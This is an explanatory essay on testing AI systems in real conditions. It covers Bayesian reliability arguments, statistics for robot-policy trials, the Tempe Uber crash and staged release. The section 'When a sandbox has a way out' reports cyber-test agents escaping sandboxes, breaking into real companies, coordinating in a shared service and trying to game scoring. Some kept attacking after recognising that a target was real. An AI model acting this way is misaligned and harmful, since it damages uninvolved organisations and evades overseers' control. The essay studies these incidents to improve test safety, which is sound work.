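Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before developers of self-driving cars did. For systems whose failure would bring down an airliner, they aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing can't show that software meets such a target. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

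Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could avoid this problem by running two programs written by separate teams, so that the system fails only if both do. If each program fails once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could measure each program's failure rate, but they couldn't assume independence, because different programmers often find the same things difficult. Testing directly for joint failures would again take billions of hours.

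Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian calculation in which an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then sees a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then only 50%. A few thousand hours of test flights without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of a few thousand more, which is far short of a billion hours. As Strigini recalls, they concluded that flying before approval added almost nothing to the confidence engineers already claimed, and that the engineers' other evidence didn't justify that confidence either.

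Human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Matching that rate is about 270 times less demanding than the target for airliners, so a large fleet can approach the amount of driving needed to demonstrate it within a few years. But some developers want their cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, which would bring the target close to the one for airliners.

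### Starting with some confidence

RAND's calculation uses no evidence about the car except how far it has driven. But engineers test components, simulate journeys and build in safeguards before they put a car on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to take evidence from this work into account.

A standard Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to say how plausible every possible death rate is. Zhao and colleagues think that few people can do this honestly, and that with few or no deaths in the data, arbitrary choices could determine the answer. In their main example, the assessor needs to state only a level of confidence, θ, that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. Their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses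 the one least favourable to the car.

With no deaths, the least favourable beliefs are easy to describe. With probability θ, the car is exactly a hundred times safer than human drivers. Otherwise its death rate is just above the human one, because a car that only narrowly misses the standard is the hardest to catch. To reach confidence c that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, it must drive

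n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

miles without a death, where p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. For 95% confidence, the results are as follows:

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs far more than RAND's figure. The two methods agree at about 50%. At 95% no driving is needed, which is logical but rather alarming, since all the evidence then comes from before the test. No number of failure-free miles can support the claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor said nothing about that beforehand.

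Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the initial confidence. One is a simple backup that stops the car safely when the main system misbehaves. If the backup uses no machine learning, engineers can check it with established methods and look at how often similar systems, checked in the same way, later proved to have faults. Simulations could also add some confidence if the assessor trusts the simulator.

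The advantage disappears if anybody dies. After one death, the same formula with 90% initial confidence requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the RAND calculation. Under the least favourable beliefs, a safe car is now almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate the team considers possible. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so if one happens, it counts heavily against the car being safe.

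The method also handles software updates. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and an assessor with 90% initial confidence has accepted it. If the company then releases version B and the assessor is certain that it is no worse than A, all of A's miles count towards B. If the assessor is 99% certain, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% certainty, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as A needed from scratch.

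This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had strong grounds for thinking that A was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but believes only that B probably isn't worse than A. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that A was nearly perfect and the update made it less safe, which A's clean miles can't rule out. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. If a company updates its software often, good evidence about what an update changed could greatly reduce the miles it needs to drive.

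All these figures assume that miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method for assessors who doubt this assumption, and finds that more additional testing is needed after consecutive failures than after the same number of failures spread out.

### When the initial confidence is wrong

An assessor can easily overestimate θ. Suppose the evidence before the drive justified only 50% confidence in the car, but the assessor set θ at 90% and approved the car after 69 million miles without a death. The assessor would calculate 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, when the evidence guaranteed only 68%. If θ should have been 10%, the evidence guaranteed only 19%. The drive would do little to reveal the mistake, because a car with the human death rate has a 47% chance of going that far without a death.

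The method is therefore conservative about everything except the most important number, the confidence in the car's safety before the driving begins. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can't yet prove that machine-learning software is correctly designed, and Strigini himself says that confidence after safe driving "depends heavily" on the confidence beforehand. It is hard to see how anyone could have justified 90% confidence in a car that had not yet driven on public roads.

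Waymo's record suggests that the hundredfold goal may be unrealistic, at least if it covers deaths in any crash that involves the car. If Waymo's cars were a hundred times safer than RAND's benchmark by that count, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would have been about 1 in 2,300, and there were two. The cars don't seem to have caused either crash, but a car can't avoid every speeding driver who runs into it. Developers could instead aim to be a hundred times better at not causing deaths, but they would then need a human benchmark that counts only the deaths drivers cause. RAND's figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts all deaths.

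## What real runs cost, and how to need fewer

Testing a robot arm at a table is much easier than testing a car on public roads, because nobody is likely to die and a run can take as little as a minute. Researchers still do very few runs, usually 20 to 40 per policy according to Badithela and colleagues. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 10 to 60 per setting, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives fewer than 15 per task.

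### What a run involves

OpenVLA is a policy that controls robot arms using camera images and written instructions. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing it with its rivals took more than 2,500 runs at three institutions and more than 100 hours of human labour, or about 2.4 minutes of labour per run. Liao and colleagues did 2,331 runs on simpler tasks at about a minute each, for a total of about 39 hours.

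For every run, somebody has to put the objects in their starting positions, start the policy, watch in case the arm hits something, judge whether the policy succeeded and record the result. Large policies also take time to compute each movement. A team with one robot can't do two runs at once, and a second robot usually needs a second person to supervise it.

Collisions can stop a motor or damage the scene, and hardware deteriorates over a long test. Snyder and colleagues shuffled the order of their runs so that any deterioration would affect both policies equally. They still lost about 550 runs to a fault in the first version of an experiment in which a robot puts a carrot on a plate. The policies' commands to rotate the gripper didn't reach the robot properly, so the team learned little from those runs about the policies it wanted to compare. It did another 300 runs with the fault corrected.

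### Toyota's 1,800 real runs

A team at Toyota Research Institute did a much larger study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), to test whether a policy does better if it learns from hundreds of tasks before getting extra training on one than if it learns only that one. The team did 1,800 real runs and, according to the institute's project page, over 47,000 simulated ones. For each combination of task, policy and condition, they did 50 real runs and usually 200 simulated ones.

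Each combination of task, policy and condition needs its own 50 runs, so the total can reach thousands. The team tested three policies on three familiar tasks in normal conditions and on five in changed conditions, which took 8 × 3 × 50 = 1,200 runs. Testing two policies on each of another five tasks, such as coring an apple or installing a bike rotor, took 500 more. In all, the team did nearly 2,700 real runs, but about 900 came from earlier rounds and didn't count towards the results.

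The policies with broad training did better overall, but the evidence on single tasks was thinner. The broadly trained policy was significantly better on two of the three familiar tasks in normal conditions and on two of the five in changed conditions. With 50 runs per policy, the team could easily have missed smaller improvements on the other tasks.

The team got more information from each run by giving partial credit. A robot that drops an apple at the last moment and one that never moves both count as failures, although the first is closer to success. The evaluators therefore answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Success rates showed a significant difference on only two of the five harder tasks, while partial credit showed one on four. Partial credit also took more work to score and left more room for mistakes. Other staff checked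 about 27% of the runs and found discrepancies in 2.3% of the success judgements and 6.25% of the answers overall.

After the tests, the team found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have harmed the policy that had only the broad training. Testing a corrected version of that policy on the familiar tasks would take another 400 real runs.

### Test flights

Live tests of military aircraft are much rarer. The US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, in California, flies about 90 aircraft on just over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Liao's team did more runs than that with one robot arm in 39 hours. The wing has to divide those missions among all the aircraft, weapons and software it tests, and each flight ties up an aircraft and the people who plan it, fly it and analyse the data.

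AI makes testing harder because a model may need retraining whenever conditions change, and each new version then needs testing in both the old and new conditions. The National Academies conclude that the Air Force's traditional process, which separates technical tests from tests of combat usefulness, wasn't designed for this.

### When a simulator pays for itself

Nobody has to pick up the apple in a simulated run, but Badithela and colleagues warn that building a simulator can take a long time, especially if it has to look realistic and reproduce the physics accurately. Zhou and colleagues add that cloth and liquids are particularly hard to simulate. Even with a working simulator, the Toyota team had to include simulated demonstrations in its training data before it could usefully test policies there.

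Simulators also change. This study used a spring 2025 version of *LBM Eval*, Toyota Research Institute's simulated test, which now has 49 tasks. A newer version followed that autumn, so anyone comparing a new policy with the published results first has to check that the version change doesn't affect the comparison. This work takes staff. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), a later study of similar policies, thanks five people for checking the evaluations, three for evaluation and data collection, and two for supporting the simulation.

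Teams also need real runs to find out whether they can trust the simulator. The Toyota team expected its policies to do better in simulation, where there is less uncertainty, but on two tasks every policy did better in reality. For the first task, turning a mug the right way up, the likely cause was that the simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, while human evaluators let the robot carry on. When the team applied the same time limit to the real runs, the real success rate was similarly low. The team hasn't yet explained the result for the second task, putting a kiwi in the centre of a table.

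As an invented example, suppose a simulator costs $200,000 to build, checking it takes 200 real runs at $50 each, and a simulated run costs $0.50. Building and checking the simulator costs $210,000, and each real run it replaces saves $49.50. It pays for itself after replacing about 4,240 real runs ($210,000 / $49.50).

The answer depends heavily on the price of a real run:

| Invented case | Simulated runs needed to break even |
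|---|---|
| Real runs at $50 | 4,240 |
| Real runs at $50, with $150,000 of simulator upkeep | 7,270 |
| Real runs at $5 | 44,700 |
| Real runs at $5,000 | 240 |

A tabletop run that takes two minutes of someone's time probably costs closer to $5 than $50. At that price, few laboratories would build a simulator just to save money on tests. At $5,000 a run, the simulator pays off quickly, but the 200 checking runs cost $1 million, five times as much as the simulator. A team would be tempted to skip some of them.

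The table is also based on the generous assumption that every simulated run replaces a real one. When Badithela and colleagues combined simulated and real runs in their estimates, they needed 20 to 25% fewer real runs. At a saving of 25% and $50 per real run, a team would have to be planning 16,000 real runs to recover $200,000, even if the simulated runs were free.

### Comparing policies under matched conditions

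Some starting positions are harder than others. If policy A happens to get the easier ones, it can look better than policy B even if it isn't. With enough runs this evens out, but a team can also remove the problem by testing both policies from the same positions.

The Toyota team ran its trials in bundles. In each bundle, it ran every policy once from the same starting position, in random order, before moving on to the next position. Changes in the lighting over the day therefore affected all the policies about equally. Between runs, an evaluator put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to an overlaid picture of the intended scene. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running, so couldn't favour one, even unintentionally.

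Matching can also reduce the number of runs needed. In an invented example, A succeeds from 60 of 100 positions and B from 70. If the two policies had started from unrelated positions, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.18, which is weak evidence of a difference. But suppose they used the same 100 positions, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 58 | 2 |
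| **A fails** | 12 | 28 |

The 86 positions where the policies did equally well don't show which is better. In the other 14, B won 12 times and A twice. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.013, the same as getting at least 12 heads or at least 12 tails in 14 coin tosses. The evidence that B is better is now fairly strong, without any extra runs.

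Matching starting positions reduces the number of runs needed if the same positions tend to be difficult for each policy. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 and similar variances, matching roughly halves the number of runs, but it doesn't reduce them at all if the outcomes are uncorrelated. The Toyota team used matching mainly to make its comparison fair. Its real starting positions matched only as closely as a person could reproduce them, while those in simulation could be repeated exactly.

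### Stopping early

Testing for significance after every ten runs and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives. A team that plans 50 runs per policy may still want to do this, because the winner can seem obvious by the twentieth run.

Suppose the two policies are equally good. The first test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Each later test is another chance to make that mistake, although the chances overlap because each test includes the earlier runs. With five evenly spaced tests, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. A team that kept testing indefinitely would almost certainly find a "significant" difference. Snyder and colleagues repeatedly applied Barnard's test, an alternative to Fisher's, to simulated results from equally good policies, and its false positive rate also exceeded 5%.

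Their own method, called STEP, avoids this by spreading the 5% over the whole test:

1. The team chooses the largest number of runs it is willing to do, say 50 per policy, and the false-positive rate it will accept, say 5%.
2. Each pair of runs adds an equal share to the allowance for false positives, here 0.1 percentage points.
3. Before the test starts, a computer works out how likely each possible score would be if the policies were equally good. It does this for many different success rates, because nobody knows the true one.
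4. The computer marks as many scores as possible as reasons to stop, without exceeding the allowance built up by that point. Scores that would rarely occur by chance use up the least allowance.
5. After each pair of runs, the team looks up the score and either stops or continues. If it reaches 50 without a decision, it reports that it couldn't tell.

After four runs of each policy, for example, the allowance is 0.4%. If two policies are equally good, the chance that a particular one succeeds all four times while the other fails all four is at most 1 in 256, or 0.39%. That is therefore about the earliest result that could end the test.

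Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to completed experiments to see when it would have stopped. In one, a robot folded a towel using two versions of a policy, one trained for longer. The success rates after 50 runs each were 56% and 92%, and STEP would have stopped after 19. In another, they tested one policy at cleaning up a spill, first with a familiar towel and mug and then with unfamiliar ones. It succeeded 80% of the time with the familiar objects and 28% with the others, and STEP would have needed only eight runs of each. That was a little lucky, since STEP needed 14 on average when the team generated new results with the same success rates.

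In the carrot experiment, OpenVLA put the carrot on the plate in 76 of 100 runs, and a rival policy, Octo, did so in 68. Neither STEP nor the other sequential methods the team tried reached a decision. STEP also reached no decision on whether Octo did worse when distracting objects appeared more often (59% versus 68% success). If these were the true rates, even an ideal sequential test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting either difference with 200 runs per policy, and would need about 500 for an 80% chance.

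The paper's headline saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential methods. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per policy in total, while the other two methods needed 554 and 578. All three saved more than 60% compared with the fixed plan of 1,500 runs, but much of that saving came from the easiest task, which needed far fewer than the 500 runs planned for it.

The towel runs also used only five starting positions, with ten repeats of each, and the spill runs used ten positions per set of objects. With so few positions, the results may not carry over to new ones. STEP also assumes that runs are independent, which repeats from the same position may not be. If a team stops early, the observed gap between policies tends to be too large, because tests tend to stop when one policy is having a lucky streak.

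### Choosing the most informative conditions

Sometimes a team has only one policy and wants to know where it works. Liao and colleagues tested a robot arm on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. They varied the position of the objects, the height of the table and the position of the camera, which gave 723 to 804 combinations per task. They tested every combination to get a complete map of the policy's performance, then asked how well a team could reconstruct that map with only 100 runs.

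The method starts by testing 30 random combinations. It uses the results to train a statistical model that predicts the robot's score for every other combination, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the combination expected to be most informative, adds the result and retrains the model, repeating these steps until the 100 runs are used up.

The most successful version has four small neural networks that make separate predictions. It measures the expected information from a combination x as

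H(y | x) − average of H(y | x, ω)

Here y is the result, ω is one of the networks, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For simplicity, suppose the robot either succeeds or fails, and two networks predict a 100% chance of success while the other two predict 0%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, but each network's own prediction has none. The expected information is one bit, because the run will show which networks are wrong. If all four networks instead predict a 50% chance, both terms are one bit and the difference is zero. The result would be just as hard to predict, but it wouldn't help to choose between the networks.

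Measured by the typical error of the predicted scores, this kind of testing usually needed 20 to 40 fewer runs out of 100 to match the best result of random testing. On a measure that also rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. Random testing was still a strong competitor, and not every version of the method beat it. Random testing also always used one type of statistical model, so part of the advantage of the four networks may come from the networks themselves rather than their choice of runs.

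For these comparisons, Liao and colleagues looked up each chosen result in their complete map instead of running the robot again, assuming that the policy does the same thing every time in the same conditions. In a real test, the method might require a low table and a camera at the back, then a high table and a camera on the right. Moving them between runs could easily take longer than a run. At a minute per run, skipping 20 to 40 runs saves only 20 to 40 minutes per task, so for a simple tabletop test it may be quicker to work through the combinations in a convenient order. The method looks more promising for tests where each run takes much more time or money than changing the conditions.

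Because the method chooses its runs deliberately, the average score over those runs isn't a fair estimate of the policy's overall performance. To estimate that, the team has to use the model's predictions for the whole map, which can be wrong in places the team hasn't tested. Using the model to choose where to collect extra demonstrations also worked less well than using observed failures. On the cup task, the average score rose by 0.45 on a three-point scale when the researchers collected demonstrations where the model confidently predicted failure, and by 0.61 when they collected them where they had seen the robot fail.

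### Letting robots reset the scene

Another approach is to reduce the human work in each run. The AutoEval system, which Zhou and colleagues built at UC Berkeley, lets researchers submit a policy to a queue and receive the results later. After each run, a model classifies a camera image as showing success or failure. A second policy then uses the same arm to put the objects back, and another model checks that they are back in place. If repeated attempts fail, or an object falls out of reach, the system calls a person.

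Preparing a new task takes one to three hours of human work. A person collects about 1,000 images of successes and failures, which takes less than ten minutes, and about 100 demonstrations of how to reset the scene. The system then does about 500 runs in 24 hours and needs human help about three times. At the pace of the OpenVLA tests, three hours of work by hand would produce only about 75 runs, so the preparation soon saves more human time than it takes.

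This works out at nearly three minutes per run, slightly slower than people were in the OpenVLA tests, but the robot can work overnight. Comparing two policies with 500 runs each, as the carrot experiment would have required, takes about 40 hours of human labour, or two days of mostly unattended running on AutoEval. Zhou and colleagues report that AutoEval's results closely match those of human evaluators, although they had set it up for only five tasks in three scenes. Somebody still has to check the automatic scoring, because a scoring model that often counts near misses as successes would do so throughout the 500 runs.

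The Berkeley team has opened several of its test stations to other researchers so that they don't have to copy the set-up, which is difficult because policies can be sensitive to small differences in lighting and camera angle. RoboArena, as Badithela and colleagues describe it, divides the work among a network of evaluators who compare policies in pairs on a common robot platform called DROID. If both policies run at the same site, they share its lighting and cameras. A network of sites can also cover more varied conditions than one laboratory.

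## The hazards of real trials, and how exposure is staged

If a robot arm drops an apple during a trial, someone can pick it up and start again, but a failed driving trial on a public road can kill a person who didn't know a test was taking place.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash to within fractions of a second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It could do this because the car had recorded what its software detected and a camera had filmed the person in the driver's seat.

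The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling mostly on a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

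The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming, but then held off braking for a whole second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over, although she got no signal that the delay had begun. Afterwards the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

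Uber was therefore relying on its employee, the vehicle operator, in the emergencies that its software handled worst. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. It names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

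### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. These were real technical problems, but Uber and Volvo solved them within nine months of the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The camera facing the operator could have compensated for the loss of the second person, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In less than a year, they still found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody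 had checked the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

The operator broke a clear rule, but she may not be solely to blame. Psychologists have long known that people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails, an effect called automation complacency, and she had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB writes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

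This means a safer car doesn't necessarily make a safer test. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its operator misses one in 100. A mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers improve the car until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the operator gets bored and misses one in ten, a mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles.

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, but that can't have justified much confidence either. By the rule of three, even 50,000 loops without a death would be compatible with a rate as high as one death in about 17,000 loops. RAND's rate for human drivers works out to about one death in 8 million loops.

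Uber already knew about this hazard. It trained its operators on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet the company had not prepared its software for such pedestrians, and it later halved the number of operators in each car.

### When a sandbox has a way out

Tests of software agents can be hazardous even though the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the companies it attacks are meant to be fictional. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations during such tests.

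OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and OpenAI's internal systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents got out through a service inside the company's research environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used another company's storage service through a customer's account and broke into a customer's application at a third company.

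Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement and published a disclosure five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

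OpenAI had several warnings before the new escape. By late May, an internal team had seen agents in training reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test run whose agents were leaving messages for one another in the shared service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity put the service out of action. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of it, closed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The new escape began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

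OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, a day after a further alert. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the unreleased model that had done most of the damage.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also reports a fault in the test itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness the agent had to exploit couldn't be exploited. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

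This investigation was much narrower than the one in Tempe. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

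After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's agents had broken into three real organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. The test instructions said the agents had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

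In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Agents attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, an agent put a harmful program on the public internet, where it ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the agent hadn't set out to attack. In the last run, an agent compromised a company's online application.

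Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the search began.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a team that had checked a few hundred transcripts would probably have found nothing. In a smaller set of tests by AISI, ten of 122 runs with live internet access produced a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. That is 8% of runs, with an exact confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. The two rates aren't comparable, since an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in, but the second suggests that unsanctioned actions aren't always rare when a system has internet access.

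Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which "arguably reasonably" mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. This is fair for much of what happened, but in all four runs against the first company, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic is rightly cautious about calling this an improvement, since there were only three incidents.

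The safeguards missing from both companies' tests had seemed unnecessary because nothing in the sandbox was real. Anthropic switched off its usual misuse filters, set no limits on where the agents could search and didn't monitor the runs as they happened. Anyone planning a trial on the live internet would have agreed the permitted targets with their owners and had somebody ready to stop the run. A simulation accidentally connected to the outside world is a real trial without these precautions or the consent of the people it affects.

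### From the test track to gradual release

Developers usually expose a system to real conditions in stages. On a test track, a dummy can take the place of a pedestrian, since testing with a person would be irresponsible. After the Tempe crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo of the same model as the car in the crash. With its factory brakes working, the Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

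A test track doesn't include hazards that nobody thought of. Thatcham knew what to stage because a woman had already died that way. This doesn't excuse Uber, which had crossing dummies on its own training course and could have tested its software against them.

In **shadow mode**, the system receives live inputs and decides what it would do, but a person drives, so the software's bad decisions can't hurt anyone. This would probably have been enough to reveal the main fault in Tempe, where the software failed to recognise a woman crossing the road. It could have failed in the same way while a human drove, though engineers would still have had to compare its labels with what was really there.

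Shadow mode can't show how the world would react to the system's decisions. Suppose the driver keeps going at 45 miles per hour while the software would have braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Three seconds later, the software's car would have been 9 metres further back, so the cameras are recording from the wrong place. The driver behind might have braked, changed lanes or run into the back of the car, but the recording contains only what that driver did when the car ahead didn't brake. The longer the software's choices differ from the human's, the less useful the recording is for judging them.

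Doctors call this kind of test a silent trial. A program might predict which patients will deteriorate, while the staff treat them as usual without seeing the predictions. The trial can show how often the predictions come true on that ward, but not whether doctors would believe the warnings or whether acting on them would help. If a nurse independently spots the danger and prevents it, the program's correct warning will look like a false alarm, which can make a good program look bad. Researchers also need to decide in advance what to do if they notice a warning that could save a patient, since withholding it would itself be harmful.

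Software agents are harder to test this way because an agent's second step usually depends on the result of its first. If nothing carries out the first command, there is no realistic second step to record.

With a **human supervisor**, the system acts and a person corrects its mistakes. This removes some of the danger, but the Tempe crash shows how much depends on the supervisor staying alert. And when the supervisor brakes, nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself a moment later. Uber asked its operators to mark each takeover as either potentially hazardous or merely odd, but they could only guess what would have happened if they hadn't taken over. Telling supervisors to wait longer before intervening would produce better evidence, but it would also lead to more crashes.

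Engineers therefore have to reconstruct the missing outcome in simulation. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own emergency brakes would have done if Uber had left them on. It couldn't know exactly how the woman would have moved, so it tried 20 versions of her walk. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. In many supervised tests, engineers instead have to work out what would have happened without the braking, which is difficult for the same reason.

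The NTSB takes Volvo's result to suggest that the brakes might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. That caution seems right, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the answer. Thatcham's test and separate European crash-avoidance tests of a similar Volvo make the result more believable.

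Developers can also keep the system in a **restricted area**. Uber's software would start only on routes that the company had mapped, and Uber ruled out motorways, heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 miles per hour, but not darkness. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour, a speed at which a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45.

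Making a trial less dangerous also reduces the evidence it provides. Uber had by then removed the one-second pause before braking, and it reported that this hadn't caused more false alarms. However, it had checked this only at 25 miles per hour or less. The result is reassuring for that loop, but it doesn't show whether the car would brake at 45 for obstacles that weren't there, which was presumably the worry that led to the pause.

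In a **gradual release**, the developer removes the supervisor or admits the public, but starts with a few vehicles or customers and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Waymo gathered much of its safety evidence this way. Starting small means a fault harms fewer people before someone finds it. This works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. A fault that kills someone once in 50 million miles has only about a 2% chance of doing so in the first million, so the developer will almost certainly see no deaths from it and expand.

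### Who takes the risk, and who agrees to it

A test often poses the greatest danger to people who did not agree to it. Uber's operators had chosen the job and received training. Its passengers could decide whether to get in, but the company had stopped carrying them in November 2017 to concentrate on development. Other road users were also exposed, and nobody had asked them. Nobody had asked Hugging Face or the organisations that Anthropic's agents attacked, either.

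It would be impossible to get consent from everyone who might cross a road. A regulator can decide on the public's behalf, but Arizona's hardly did, since the state required no safety plan or application from companies that tested with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a plan for preventing crashes and operator inattention, and have a group of experts assess the plan before issuing a permit. It also wanted developers across the country to submit safety reports to the federal government, which would evaluate them. These reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held a testing permit in California alone.

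The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a procedure for some real trials. Article 60 covers trials outside regulatory sandboxes of high-risk systems in areas listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. The company must first send a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The company must also register the trial. The trial may run for six months, and for another six if the company notifies the authority and explains why.

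Participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people concerned. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company must also report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't deal with the problem immediately. It remains liable for any damage.

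These rules suit a program that ranks job applicants, because an employer can ignore the ranking. They would be hard to apply to a car, because nobody can reverse a collision, and the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle-approval laws. The consent rule also protects only people who take part in the test, which may not include passers-by. These rules wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, because a company that believes it is running a simulation doesn't apply for permission to run a real trial.

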